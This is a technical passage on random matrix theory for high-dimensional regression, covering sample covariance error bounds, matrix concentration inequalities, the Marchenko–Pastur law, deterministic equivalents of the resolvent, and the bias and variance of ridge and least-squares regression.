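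The exact constants for identity covariance come from a theorem that Bai and Yin published in 1993. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent with a finite fourth moment, then for γ ≤ 1 the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ̂ converge to

(1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)².

The operator norm of the error converges to the larger of the two distances from 1, which is (1 + √γ)² − 1 = 2√γ + γ. In *Exact Spectral Norm Error of Sample Covariance*, Han (2022) extends this expression to an upper bound for normal inputs with any covariance:

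E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ (1 + B/√r) ‖Σ‖ (2√(r/n) + r/n).

The factors 2 and 1 in the last bracket cannot be smaller, because the bound would then contradict the Bai–Yin theorem. The proof compares an optimisation problem over the whole random matrix with a simpler one that contains only two independent normal vectors, one with n coordinates and one with d. Their lengths, √n and √d, lead to the two terms in 1 + √γ.

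| d/n | Samples per input variable | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Operator norm of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

At γ = 1/2, all true eigenvalues are 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.91. "Exact limits from quadratic forms" derives their limiting distribution. In the worst directions, the sample understates the variance by a factor of nearly 12 or overstates it by a factor of nearly 3. The largest sample eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest. The last row gives the limit for samples like Johnstone's ten observations of ten variables.

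The net argument gives much worse constants. For normal inputs, Bernstein's inequality can be replaced with the sharper exponential bound for a sum of squared normal variables. Even then, the net of 9^d points guarantees only that the error at γ = 1/2 is below about 7.5, while the true error is 1.91. Choosing the best spacing of the points lowers this bound to about 6.0.

The row for γ = 0.05 applies to the statistician with 1,000 samples and 50 inputs. The sample variance is off by 50% in the worst direction, but the classical and proportional formulas for the excess error of least squares differ by only 5%. This difference is smaller because the excess error adds up contributions from all directions, and Σ̂ is far more accurate in most of them than in the worst one. Reducing the error in the worst direction to below 10% takes about 420 samples per input variable.

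A bound that holds for every direction u also holds for every linear predictor uᵀx, since uᵀΣ̂u is the predictor's mean square on the training data and uᵀΣu is its mean square on new data. "Bounds that hold for all predictors at once" gives the consequences for test error.

### Concentration without consistency

Although the operator norm of Σ̂ − Σ need not go to zero in the proportional regime, it concentrates around its own mean. Koltchinskii and Lounici prove that for normal inputs with r ≤ n and every t ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t),

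| ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ − E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ | ≤ B ‖Σ‖ max{√(t/n), t/n}.

If r exceeds n, the first term in the maximum gains a factor √(r/n). At a fixed ratio, the error therefore varies by at most order 1/√n around a mean that does not shrink.

The dimension drops out of this inequality because the proof does not count directions. The operator norm ‖X‖ of the data matrix is already a maximum over directions, so no union bound is needed. If the nd entries of X change by a total Euclidean distance s, ‖X‖ changes by at most s. When the entries are independent standard normal variables, any function of them with this property lies within t of its mean with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t²/2), however many entries there are. The mean of ‖X‖ is about √n + √d, so the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, which is ‖X‖²/n, varies by at most about 2(1 + √γ)t/√n. This argument controls the spread of ‖X‖ around its mean, but the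 mean itself has to be estimated separately. For the error itself, Koltchinskii and Lounici need an additional truncation step, since Σ̂ is quadratic in the entries and can change quickly when they are large.

The actual spread is smaller still. For normal inputs with identity covariance, Johnstone proved a limit law for the largest eigenvalue at a fixed aspect ratio in 2001, which El Karoui later extended to other growth rates. It gives the following approximate values at γ = 1/2:

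| d | n | Standard deviation of the error in a fixed direction | Mean of the worst error | Standard deviation of the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.100 | 1.82 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 1.90 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.010 | 1.91 | 0.004 |

With 20,000 samples, one can predict the worst error over all directions to within about half a percent before seeing the data, but that error is nearly twice the variance being estimated.

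### Effective rank in place of the dimension

The net argument bounds the variance in every direction by the largest variance, ‖Σ‖. This loosens the result only slightly when the eigenvalues of Σ are comparable. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) explains that the bound in terms of d has the right order if the eigenvalues are bounded above and away from zero, but that the effective rank is the right measure when they decay fast.

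For example, let the jth input variable have variance 1/√j, with d = 10,000 and n = 20,000. The trace of Σ is about 199 and the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the effective rank r is about 199. The main term of Han's bound, 2√(r/n) + r/n, is about 0.21, compared with 1.91 for identity covariance. If n and d grow with d/n fixed at 1/2, the effective rank grows only like 2√d, so the error goes to zero and the sample covariance is consistent in operator norm. *New asymptotic results in principal component analysis* (2016) states the general condition for consistency with normal inputs, which is that r/n goes to zero. In the proportional regime, consistency therefore fails only when the effective rank is comparable to n.

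This kind of consistency is weaker than it looks, because it measures the error relative to the largest variance. In the example, the last input variable has a variance of only 0.01, so an error of 0.21 would be 21 times its size. The relative error is what matters for unpenalised least squares. With λ = 0 and d < n, its variance is

(σ²/n) Tr[ΣΣ̂⁻¹] = (σ²/n) Tr[(Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2))⁻¹],

and for inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z the matrix in the inner brackets is the sample covariance of z. Its eigenvalues still spread from 0.09 to 2.91 at γ = 1/2, whatever Σ is. Decaying eigenvalues can help only a method that suppresses the low-variance directions, as the ridge penalty does.

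The effective rank also determines only the order of the error. Han shows this for a spiked covariance, in which a few directions have variance 1 + h and all others have variance 1. With one such direction, γ = 1/2 and h = 10, the error converges to 2.75, or 25% of the largest eigenvalue of Σ, while the main term of the effective-rank bound gives about 47%. For large h, the error grows like √(γh) and the largest eigenvalue grows like h.

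A small spike has no effect on the error. The largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ depends on the spike only when h exceeds √γ, about 0.71 here, and the operator norm of Σ̂ − Σ stays at its value for identity covariance until h = 1 + √γ, about 1.71. Between these two thresholds, the spike is visible in the eigenvalues of Σ̂, but the largest error still comes from the other directions.

### The logarithm in matrix Bernstein bounds

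A second general method avoids nets altogether. It writes the error as a sum of independent random matrices,

Σ̂ − Σ = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i x_iᵀ − Σ),

and imitates the proof of the scalar Bernstein inequality with matrix exponentials. The sum S is now a matrix, and the proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of exp(θS), for some θ > 0, by the trace. The trace adds up all d eigenvalues, so the result, the matrix Bernstein inequality, has a factor d in front of the exponential:

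P(‖S‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2d exp(−(t²/2)/(τ² + Mt/3)).

Here S is a sum of independent symmetric matrices with mean zero, M is an upper bound on their operator norms, and τ² is the operator norm of the mean of S². For the right-hand side to be small, the exponent must exceed log d in magnitude, whereas the union bound over the net requires it to exceed d log 9.

The smaller cost does not make the bound better overall, because M and τ depend on the full lengths of the inputs instead of their one-dimensional projections. If ‖x‖² never exceeds K² Tr Σ for some K ≥ 1, Vershynin obtains

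E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ B ‖Σ‖ (√(K² r log d/n) + K² r log d/n).

This result does not require sub-Gaussian projections, and the effective rank appears in it automatically. The logarithm raises the required sample size from order d to order d log d, which is acceptable for many purposes. At a fixed ratio γ, however, it makes the bound diverge as d grows. With identity covariance and γ = 1/2, the term r log d/n rises from 3.5 at d = 1,000 to 6.9 at d = 1,000,000, while the true error for normal inputs stays near 1.91. The bound therefore cannot be used to prove that the error remains bounded or to find its limit.

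For some distributions, the logarithmic factor in the sample size is necessary. Let x be √d times a coordinate vector chosen uniformly at random. The covariance is the identity and every input has length exactly √d. The sample covariance Σ̂ is diagonal, and its jth diagonal entry is d/n times the number of inputs that point along coordinate j. With d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, about 135 coordinates never occur, so their sample variance is zero, while the most frequent one typically occurs about eight times, for a sample variance of 4. Seeing every coordinate at least once takes about d log d samples. Although the norm is constant, the projection on a coordinate is usually zero and occasionally √d, so no fixed sub-Gaussian constant works in all dimensions.

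For sub-Gaussian inputs, the logarithm comes only from the method of proof. Koltchinskii and Lounici remove it with generic chaining, which refines the net argument by using a sequence of increasingly fine nets. Finer nets add more events to the union bound, but each event is less likely because it involves a smaller difference between neighbouring points.

### Sharper matrix inequalities

A more general explanation of the logarithm comes from Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*. They start with a random matrix S = g₁A₁ + … + g_m A_m, where the A_k are fixed symmetric d × d matrices and the g_k are independent standard normal variables. With τ² = ‖A₁² + … + A_m²‖, an older inequality states that, up to constant factors, E‖S‖ lies between τ and τ√(log d). Two examples show that both ends of this range occur:

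- If S is diagonal with independent standard normal entries, then τ = 1, and ‖S‖ is the largest of d normal variables in absolute value, which is of order √(log d).
- If S is a full symmetric matrix of independent standard normal entries, then τ = √d and ‖S‖ is about 2√d, with no logarithm.

The difference is whether the matrices A_k commute (A_jA_k = A_kA_j), as diagonal matrices do. The standard proofs reorder products of the A_k as if they all commuted, so they always give the worst-case bound.

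The new bound measures the departure from this case by a parameter ν, where ν² is the operator norm of the d² × d² covariance matrix of the entries of S:

E‖S‖ ≤ ‖S_free‖ + B √(ντ) (log d)^(3/4).

The leading term is the norm of an idealised version of S in which the limits of very large independent random matrices replace the numbers g_k. This construction comes from free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute. The norm lies between τ and 2τ and can be computed from a formula. In the diagonal example ν = τ = 1, so the logarithm remains in the bound. In the full matrix ν is at most √2, so the second term is of order d^(1/4)(log d)^(3/4), which is negligible next to √d.

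For sample covariances of normal inputs, Bandeira and colleagues recover the leading term ‖Σ‖(2√(r/n) + r/n) with its exact constants. When r is at most n, the remainder is of order

‖Σ‖ ((log(n + d))^(3/4)/n^(1/4) + (log(n + d))^(3/2)/n^(1/2)).

At a fixed ratio of d to n, the remainder goes to zero, so the logarithm no longer prevents an exact limit, but the convergence is slow. If the unspecified constant were 1, the remainder for identity covariance would be about 1.2 at n = 2,000 and d = 1,000, and still about 0.3 at n = 1,000,000 and d = 500,000. Han's bound, which has no logarithm, is better for independent normal samples with a common covariance. But the free-probability method also covers normal samples that depend on one another or have different covariances, and a companion result extends it to sums of arbitrary independent bounded matrices.

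Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Intrinsic dimension concentration inequalities for self-adjoint operators*, improve the factor in front of the exponential instead. The trace of exp(θS) equals d even when S = 0, so directions in which S barely varies count as much as any other. They use cosh(θS) − I, which vanishes at S = 0, and obtain for sub-Gaussian sums

P(‖S‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2 (Tr V/‖V‖) exp(−t²/(2‖V‖)),

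where V is a matrix bound on the variance of S. The ratio Tr V/‖V‖, the effective rank of V, replaces d, so the inequality remains useful when d is infinite. Earlier inequalities of this type had a constant of 8 or 14 where this one has 2. With an effective rank of 1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the improvement lowers the guaranteed bound on ‖S‖ by 5 to 7%. But the logarithm of the effective rank remains, and for identity covariance the effective rank is still d. In the well-conditioned proportional case, the inequality therefore sharpens the constants without removing the growth with log d.

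## Exact limits from quadratic forms

The sample covariance Σ̂ stays wrong by a fixed amount in its worst direction, but the errors of ridge regression do not depend on that direction alone. The bias and variance formulas contain Σ̂ only inside traces and quadratic forms, which sum contributions from many directions. These sums concentrate around predictable values, which can be found from an equation that the sums approximately satisfy.

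### The resolvent

Both formulas contain the matrix

R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹,

the resolvent of Σ̂. In this notation the bias is λ²βᵀRΣRβ and the variance is (σ²/n) Tr[ΣΣ̂R²]. The resolvent has the same eigenvectors as Σ̂, and each eigenvalue s of Σ̂ becomes 1/(s + λ). Since s is never negative, the operator norm of R is at most 1/λ for every possible data set.

The resolvent also determines the eigenvalue distribution of Σ̂. If the eigenvalues are s₁, …, s_d, then Tr R/d is the average of 1/(s_j + λ), and knowing this average for all λ > 0 is enough to recover the distribution.

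Louart and Couillet point out that R does not generally behave like (Σ + λI)⁻¹. For Σ = I, γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the limit of Tr R/d is 1.48, whereas replacing R with (Σ + λI)⁻¹ gives 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. The sample eigenvalues s average about 1, but they are spread out, and the small ones raise the average of 1/(s + λ) by more than the large ones lower it.

### Removing one sample

The Hanson–Wright inequality does not apply to x_iᵀRx_i, because R depends on x_i. Let R_i be the resolvent without the ith sample,

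R_i = (Σ̂ − x_i x_iᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹,

and let q_i = x_iᵀR_i x_i/n. Putting the sample back adds a matrix of rank one, and the rank-one inverse formula (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives its exact effect:

R = R_i − (1/n) R_i x_i x_iᵀR_i / (1 + q_i).

Multiplying by x_i on the right gives Rx_i = R_i x_i/(1 + q_i), and therefore x_iᵀRx_i/n = q_i/(1 + q_i).

These quantities satisfy an exact identity. Taking the trace of (Σ̂ + λI)R = I gives Tr[Σ̂R] + λ Tr R = d. Because Σ̂ is the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, Tr[Σ̂R] is the sum of the n numbers x_iᵀRx_i/n. Hence

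Σ_i q_i/(1 + q_i) = d − λ Tr R.

The input x_i is independent of R_i, so q_i is close to Tr[ΣR_i]/n by the Hanson–Wright inequality. The Frobenius norm in that inequality is at most √d‖Σ‖/λ, so the deviation is at most of order √d/(nλ), which falls like 1/√n when the ratio d/n and the penalty λ are fixed. A union bound over all n samples adds only a factor of √(log n).

The trace Tr[ΣR_i] still depends on i, but only slightly. By the rank-one formula,

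Tr[ΣR_i] − Tr[ΣR] = (1/n) x_iᵀR_iΣR_i x_i / (1 + q_i).

The operator norm of R_i is at most 1/λ, so the right-hand side is at most (‖Σ‖/λ) q_i/(1 + q_i), which is less than ‖Σ‖/λ. After division by n, removing a sample changes the trace by at most order 1/n. All the q_i are therefore close to the single number q = Tr[ΣR]/n, and the identity becomes

nq/(1 + q) ≈ d − λ Tr R.

For normal inputs with Σ = I, n = 2,000, d = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, q is about 0.74. The q_i scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and removing one sample changes Tr R/n by about 0.0005.

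### The Marchenko–Pastur law

When Σ = I, Tr R equals nq, so the equation contains only one unknown. Dividing by n gives q/(1 + q) = γ − λq, or

λq² + (1 + λ − γ)q − γ = 0.

This quadratic has exactly one positive root, which depends only on γ and λ. The random number q nearly satisfies the equation, so it must be close to that root. At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the root is 0.742, and Tr R/d = q/γ = 1.48, as stated above.

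The same equation gives the density of the sample eigenvalues. Set λ = −s − iη, where s is positive, η is small and positive, and i is here the imaginary unit. The imaginary part of 1/(s_j + λ) is then

η/((s_j − s)² + η²).

As a function of s, this is a bump centred at s_j with width about η and area π. The imaginary part of Tr R/d, divided by π, is therefore a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) uses the same inversion formula to recover the density, first letting the matrix become large and then taking the smoothing width to zero.

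At λ = −s the quadratic becomes

sq² − (1 − γ − s)q + γ = 0.

Its roots have an imaginary part exactly when (1 − γ − s)² < 4γs, which means that s lies between

s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)².

Dividing the imaginary part of the root by πγ gives the Marchenko–Pastur density

f(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs), for s₋ ≤ s ≤ s₊.

If d exceeds n, the matrix Σ̂ has rank at most n, so at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero. They form a point mass of 1 − 1/γ at zero, and the density has the remaining mass 1/γ. The equation for q gives the same point mass. As λ goes to zero with γ > 1, q grows without bound, so q/(1 + q) approaches 1 and λq approaches γ − 1. Hence λ Tr R/d, whose limit is the fraction of zero eigenvalues, approaches 1 − 1/γ.

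At γ = 1/2 the edges solve s² − 3s + 1/4 = 0, so they are (3 ± √8)/2, or 0.086 and 2.914, matching the spread given in the previous section. The eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance γ = 1/2. Their distribution is strongly skewed, with a peak at about 0.17, and about 58% of them are below 1. The law describes only proportions of eigenvalues, so ruling out a few stray ones beyond the edges requires a separate result, the Bai–Yin theorem.

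The derivation requires only that quadratic forms in the inputs concentrate, so coin-flip and normal coordinates give the same law. Without that concentration, the law can change. In the earlier example with identity covariance, where each input is the zero vector with probability 1/2, only about n/2 inputs contribute to Σ̂, which then has the eigenvalue distribution for the ratio 2γ. At γ = 1/2, the eigenvalues spread from 0 to 4.

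### General covariance and the effective regularisation

For a general Σ, the traces Tr R and Tr[ΣR] differ, so the equation has two unknowns. Approximating R itself supplies the missing relation. Louart and Couillet look for a deterministic matrix close to R. In the present setting it has the form M = (cΣ + λI)⁻¹, with a constant c still to be chosen. The difference is exactly

M − R = R(Σ̂ − cΣ)M.

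The rank-one formula gives RΣ̂ as the average of the n matrices R_i x_i x_iᵀ/(1 + q_i). Since x_i is independent of R_i, we can replace x_i x_iᵀ by its mean Σ, q_i by q and R_i by R, so RΣ̂ behaves like RΣ/(1 + q). The difference therefore vanishes when c = 1/(1 + q). *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses the same form for its resolvent, with an expected leave-one-out trace in place of q.

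Now define λ* = λ(1 + q). Multiplying the approximation by λ gives

λR ≈ λ*(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹.

To find λ*, multiply both sides by Σ, take the trace and divide by n. The left-hand side becomes λq, which equals λ* − λ. After division by λ*, the result is

n(1 − λ/λ*) = Tr[Σ(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹].

For λ > 0 this equation has exactly one positive solution, because as λ* increases from λ, the left-hand side rises from 0 towards n while the right-hand side falls towards 0.

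The number λ* is the effective regularisation. Without noise, the error in the ridge coefficients is −λRβ. With the true covariance Σ and the penalty λ*, the error would be −λ*(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹β. The two errors agree in every fixed direction, so ridge regression on n samples shrinks the coefficients, on average, as if it used Σ and λ*. Since q is positive, λ* exceeds λ whenever λ > 0. Atanasov and colleagues call λ* a renormalised ridge penalty, a term borrowed from physics.

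If Σ has eigenvalues σ₁, …, σ_d, the right-hand side of the equation is the sum of σ_j/(σ_j + λ*). A direction contributes almost 1 if its variance is far above λ* and almost 0 if it is far below, so the sum is a soft count of the directions the regression can resolve. Atanasov and colleagues call this count, divided by the dimension, the first degrees of freedom of Σ.

For identity covariance, the equation for λ* is again quadratic, and its solutions are:

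| Penalty λ | λ* at γ = 0.05 | λ* at γ = 0.5 | λ* at γ = 1 | λ* at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.020 | 0.105 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.174 | 0.370 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.62 | 2.41 |

With 20 samples per input variable, λ* is only about 3 to 5% larger than λ, so the classical approach of replacing Σ̂ with Σ works well. With one sample for every two variables, λ* stays near 1 however small λ is.

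The value of λ* can also be estimated without knowing Σ. By the exact identity, Tr[Σ̂R]/n is close to q/(1 + q), which equals 1 − λ/λ*. Hence

λ* ≈ λ/(1 − Tr[Σ̂R]/n),

and everything on the right comes from the training inputs. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, prove that the corresponding estimate of 1/λ* has an error of order 1/n. They use it to choose α and λ in the estimator αR of the inverse covariance. The loss of their data-driven choice exceeds the smallest loss over the allowed range of α and λ by only order 1/n.

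### Minimum-norm interpolation with twice as many inputs as samples

If d < n, the soft count is below n for every positive λ*, so λ* goes to zero as λ does. If d > n and Σ has full rank, λ* approaches a positive limit as λ goes to zero, and the soft count at that limit equals n. For identity covariance the equation becomes n = d/(1 + λ*), so λ* = γ − 1. At γ = 2, λ* = 1, so the minimum-norm interpolator halves the coefficients on average, as ridge regression with the true covariance and a penalty of 1 would, even though it has no explicit penalty.

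This result also follows from geometry. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β onto the space spanned by the n training inputs. For normal inputs, this is a random n-dimensional subspace of a 2n-dimensional space, so the projection retains half of β on average.

Suppose instead that half of the 2n directions have variance 1 and the other half have variance 0.01. The condition that the soft count equals n is

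1/(1 + λ*) + 0.01/(0.01 + λ*) = 1,

with the solution λ* = 0.1. The interpolator now loses on average about 9% of the coefficients in the high-variance directions and 91% in the low-variance ones. The low-variance inputs give it enough freedom to fit the data exactly, and for the high-variance inputs they act much like a modest penalty.

### An error in a common proof step

Replacing x_i x_iᵀ by its mean takes more care in a quadratic form than in a trace. Each of the n terms in a trace is close to its mean, but the ith term in uᵀRu, for a fixed unit vector u, contains a product of two one-dimensional projections of x_i. This product varies by about as much as its typical size, so only the average over i can be predictable.

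The average of the quadratic forms x_iᵀC_i x_i can be unpredictable even when each x_i is independent of its matrix C_i, contrary to a widely used lemma published by Rubio and Mestre in 2011. Stark and Dörnemann give a counterexample in which each input consists of two fair coin flips worth +1 or −1. The matrix C_i has zeros on its diagonal, and both other entries equal half the product of all the flips in the other samples. It is therefore independent of x_i, and its trace is zero. But x_iᵀC_i x_i equals the product of all 2n flips for every i, so the average is always +1 or −1, however large n is.

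Resolvents avoid this problem because removing another sample barely changes R_i, so the n terms depend on one another only weakly. Stark and Dörnemann use this to prove a correct averaging lemma for sample covariances. Many papers on regression, covariance estimation and portfolio theory use the 2011 lemma or the theorem Rubio and Mestre derived from it. The counterexample does not imply that these papers' conclusions are false, and Stark and Dörnemann independently prove a version of the theorem for sample covariances.

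### What a deterministic equivalent guarantees

The matrix (λ*/λ)(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹ is a deterministic equivalent of R. A deterministic matrix B is an equivalent of a random matrix A if Tr[Θ(A − B)] goes to zero for suitable deterministic matrices Θ. Taking Θ = I/d compares normalised traces, and taking Θ = uuᵀ compares quadratic forms in a fixed vector u. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) requires uᵀ(A − B)v to go to zero for all pairs of deterministic vectors of bounded length. If the operator norms are bounded, this implies that the difference between the normalised traces also goes to zero.

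The minimum-norm example at γ = 2 shows the limits of this guarantee. As λ goes to zero, λR approaches the projection Q onto the directions orthogonal to all training inputs, and its deterministic equivalent is I/2. The normalised trace of Q is exactly 1/2. For a fixed unit vector u, normal inputs and n = 1,000, uᵀQu has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so the equivalent is accurate in almost any direction chosen in advance. However, the eigenvalues of Q are all 0 or 1, so the equivalent is off by 1/2, the largest possible error, along every eigenvector of Q. The operator norm of Q − I/2 is therefore exactly 1/2 in every dimension.

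For the same reason, the vector u must not depend on the data. For example, at γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1 with identity covariance, x_iᵀRx_i/n is close to 0.43, but the deterministic equivalent gives about 0.74.

Squaring the equivalent is also not allowed. Since Q is a projection, Q² = Q, so uᵀQ²u is close to 1/2. The square of I/2 would give 1/4. This matters for ridge regression because both the bias and the variance contain two resolvents. The bias contains RΣR, and Stark and Dörnemann prove that, in traces and fixed quadratic forms,

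RΣR ≈ (λ*/λ)² RΣ̂R.

The right-hand side is easier to handle because RΣ̂R = R − λR², which is the derivative of λR with respect to λ. Deterministic equivalents can be differentiated if they hold uniformly for λ in a neighbourhood, so the approximation for λR gives

λ²RΣR ≈ (λ*)² (dλ*/dλ) Σ(Σ + λ*I)⁻².

In the example, λ* = 1 and dλ*/dλ = 2, so the right-hand side is I/2, the correct value. Squaring alone would omit the factor dλ*/dλ. "Least squares and ridge regression" uses this result to calculate the bias and handles the variance similarly.

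### How fast the errors vanish

For a fixed penalty, Stark and Dörnemann bound the error from replacing R with its equivalent in Tr[ΘR] by order ‖Θ‖_F/√n. A quadratic form in a fixed unit vector has ‖Θ‖_F = 1, so the bound is of order 1/√n. The normalised trace has ‖Θ‖_F = 1/√d, so the bound is of order 1/n. Averages over r fixed orthogonal directions fall in between, with a bound of order 1/√(nr).

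Traces converge at the faster rate because the sample eigenvalues are correlated in a way that makes their deviations cancel. With n = 2,000, d = 1,000 and normal inputs, the average of the sample eigenvalues is the mean of two million squared normal variables, so its standard deviation is only 0.001. The average of 1,000 independent draws from the Marchenko–Pastur law would have a standard deviation of about 0.022.

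In ridge regression the variance is a trace, while the bias is a quadratic form in β, so their approximation errors differ. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved error bounds of order n^(−1/2) and believed, from a central-limit heuristic, that this order was correct. Cheng and Montanari confirm this order for the bias but improve the variance bound to 1/n, up to logarithms and an arbitrarily small power of n. They attribute the improvement to the same correlation between eigenvalues.

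| Source | Penalty | Error in the variance | Error in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | positive | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Cheng and Montanari | positive | nearly n^(−1), relative | nearly n^(−1/2), relative |
| Stark and Dörnemann | positive | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
| Hastie and colleagues | zero, d > n | n^(−1/7) | n^(−1/7) |
| Cheng and Montanari | zero, d > n | n^(−1/14), relative | n^(−1/28), relative |
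| Cheng and Montanari | zero, d < n | n^(−1/5), relative | none (the bias is zero) |

"Relative" means that the bound is a fraction of the predicted bias or variance, which is more informative when that quantity is small. The results also differ in their assumptions. Hastie and colleagues require bounded moments of every order and a ratio d/n that stays away from 1. Cheng and Montanari assume sub-Gaussian coordinates or convex concentration. Stark and Dörnemann need only bounded fourth moments and a bounded ‖Σ‖, and they allow d = n and a singular Σ. However, their theorem doesn't give a rate at which the probability of a large error goes to zero, whereas both earlier results bound that probability by any chosen power of 1/n.

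The method also works when each sample has its own covariance. *Resolvent convergence under heterogeneous second-moment profiles and quadratic-form control* (2021) treats this case and gives finite-sample bounds in terms of how much the quadratic forms fluctuate.

### Small penalties and the interpolation threshold

The rates for zero penalty are much slower. Ignoring constants, at n = 1,000,000, n^(−1/2) is 0.001, but n^(−1/7) is about 0.14 and n^(−1/28) is about 0.61. Cheng and Montanari do not expect their exponents to be the best possible. In their simulations of minimum-norm interpolation, the formulas were more accurate than the theorems guarantee.

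The difficulty is that the leave-one-out argument uses the bound 1/λ on the operator norm of the resolvent to control both the fluctuation of q_i and the effect of removing a sample, and both resulting bounds diverge as λ goes to zero. Only a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Σ̂ can replace 1/λ. Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing to the variance, because of the factor Σ̂ in ΣΣ̂R², and the factor λ² keeps their contribution to the bias finite. We therefore need to bound the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, s_min, away from zero.

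Cheng and Montanari compare the unpenalised estimator with ridge regression at a small positive penalty, which leaves three errors to bound. The first is the formula's error at that penalty, and its bound grows as the penalty shrinks. The other two are the changes in the true bias or variance and in the formula when the penalty drops to zero. These shrink with the penalty, but the bounds on the changes in the true bias and variance depend on s_min staying away from zero. Balancing the three bounds gives the small exponents. Hastie and colleagues rely on a local law, a theorem by Knowles and Yin that controls the resolvent even when its parameter approaches the eigenvalues.

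For identity covariance, s_min is close to (1 − √γ)². This is about 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.17 at γ = 2, but only 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0024 at γ = 1.1. In general, s_min stays away from zero with high probability if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ does and d/n stays a fixed distance from 1. At the interpolation threshold d/n = 1, where least squares first fits the training data exactly, s_min is of order 1/n² for normal inputs. This eigenvalue alone then contributes an amount of order n to Tr[Σ̂⁻¹]/n, the factor that multiplies σ² in the variance of least squares. The few smallest eigenvalues dominate the trace and vary from one data set to the next, so Tr[Σ̂⁻¹]/n does not converge to a deterministic value.

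A fixed positive penalty prevents this, because no direction can then contribute more than 1/λ to Tr R, which is why Stark and Dörnemann can include d = n. The threshold still affects how strongly the errors depend on the penalty. For identity covariance at γ = 1, λ* is close to √λ when λ is small, so dλ*/dλ, which multiplies the bias, grows like 1/(2√λ). At λ = 0.01, this derivative is about 5.5, compared with 1.9 at γ = 0.5 and 2.0 at γ = 2.

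## Least squares and ridge regression

The deterministic equivalents turn the bias and variance of ridge regression into explicit functions of Σ, β, σ² and the penalty λ. The approximation for λ²RΣR from the previous section gives the bias directly. Because Σ̂R² is the derivative of λR with respect to λ, the variance is σ² times the derivative of λTr[ΣR]/n. That trace term is λq, which is close to λ* − λ. Hence, up to errors that vanish in the limit,

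bias = (dλ*/dλ) (λ*)² βᵀΣ(Σ + λ*I)⁻²β,

variance = σ² (dλ*/dλ − 1).

Differentiating the equation that defines λ* gives

dλ*/dλ = 1/(1 − D/n), where D = Tr[Σ²(Σ + λ*I)⁻²].

Like the soft count in the equation for λ*, D counts the directions that the regression can resolve, but it gives a direction with variance σ_j the smaller weight σ_j²/(σ_j + λ*)². Cheng and Montanari write the variance as σ²D/(n − D). They compare ridge regression on n random inputs with a simpler problem, in which the regression uses the true covariance, the penalty λ* and noise of variance σ²/n. The simpler problem has bias (λ*)²βᵀΣ(Σ + λ*I)⁻²β and variance σ²D/n. Ridge regression on n random inputs multiplies both by 1/(1 − D/n).

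### Fewer inputs than samples

If d < n and Σ has full rank, λ* goes to zero with λ, and D goes to d. The bias vanishes, and the excess error of least squares becomes σ²d/(n − d), which converges to

σ²γ/(1 − γ).

This limit depends on neither β nor Σ, as long as the eigenvalues of Σ stay away from zero. Hastie and colleagues trace it to work on random matrices by Girko and Serdobolskii, starting in the 1990s, and to research on wireless communication from the late 1990s.

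For normal inputs, an elementary argument gives the exact mean at finite n and d. We can take Σ = I, because the variance of unpenalised least squares is the same for every full-rank Σ. Given the inputs, it equals σ²Tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹]. The jth diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from the jth column of X to the space spanned by the other d − 1 columns. Since the jth column is a standard normal vector with n coordinates and independent of the others, this squared distance is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard normal variables. The mean of its reciprocal is 1/(n − d − 1), so the expected excess error is

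σ²d/(n − d − 1) for d ≤ n − 2.

With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the three formulas give:

| Inputs d | Classical, d/n | Proportional, d/(n − d) | Exact for normal inputs, d/(n − d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 9.09 |

The classical formula is nearly right at d = 50, but it is too low by a factor of two at d = 500 and by a factor of ten at d = 900. At d = 900, the part of each column orthogonal to the other 899 lies in a subspace of only 101 of the 1,000 dimensions, so the data contain little separate information about each coefficient.

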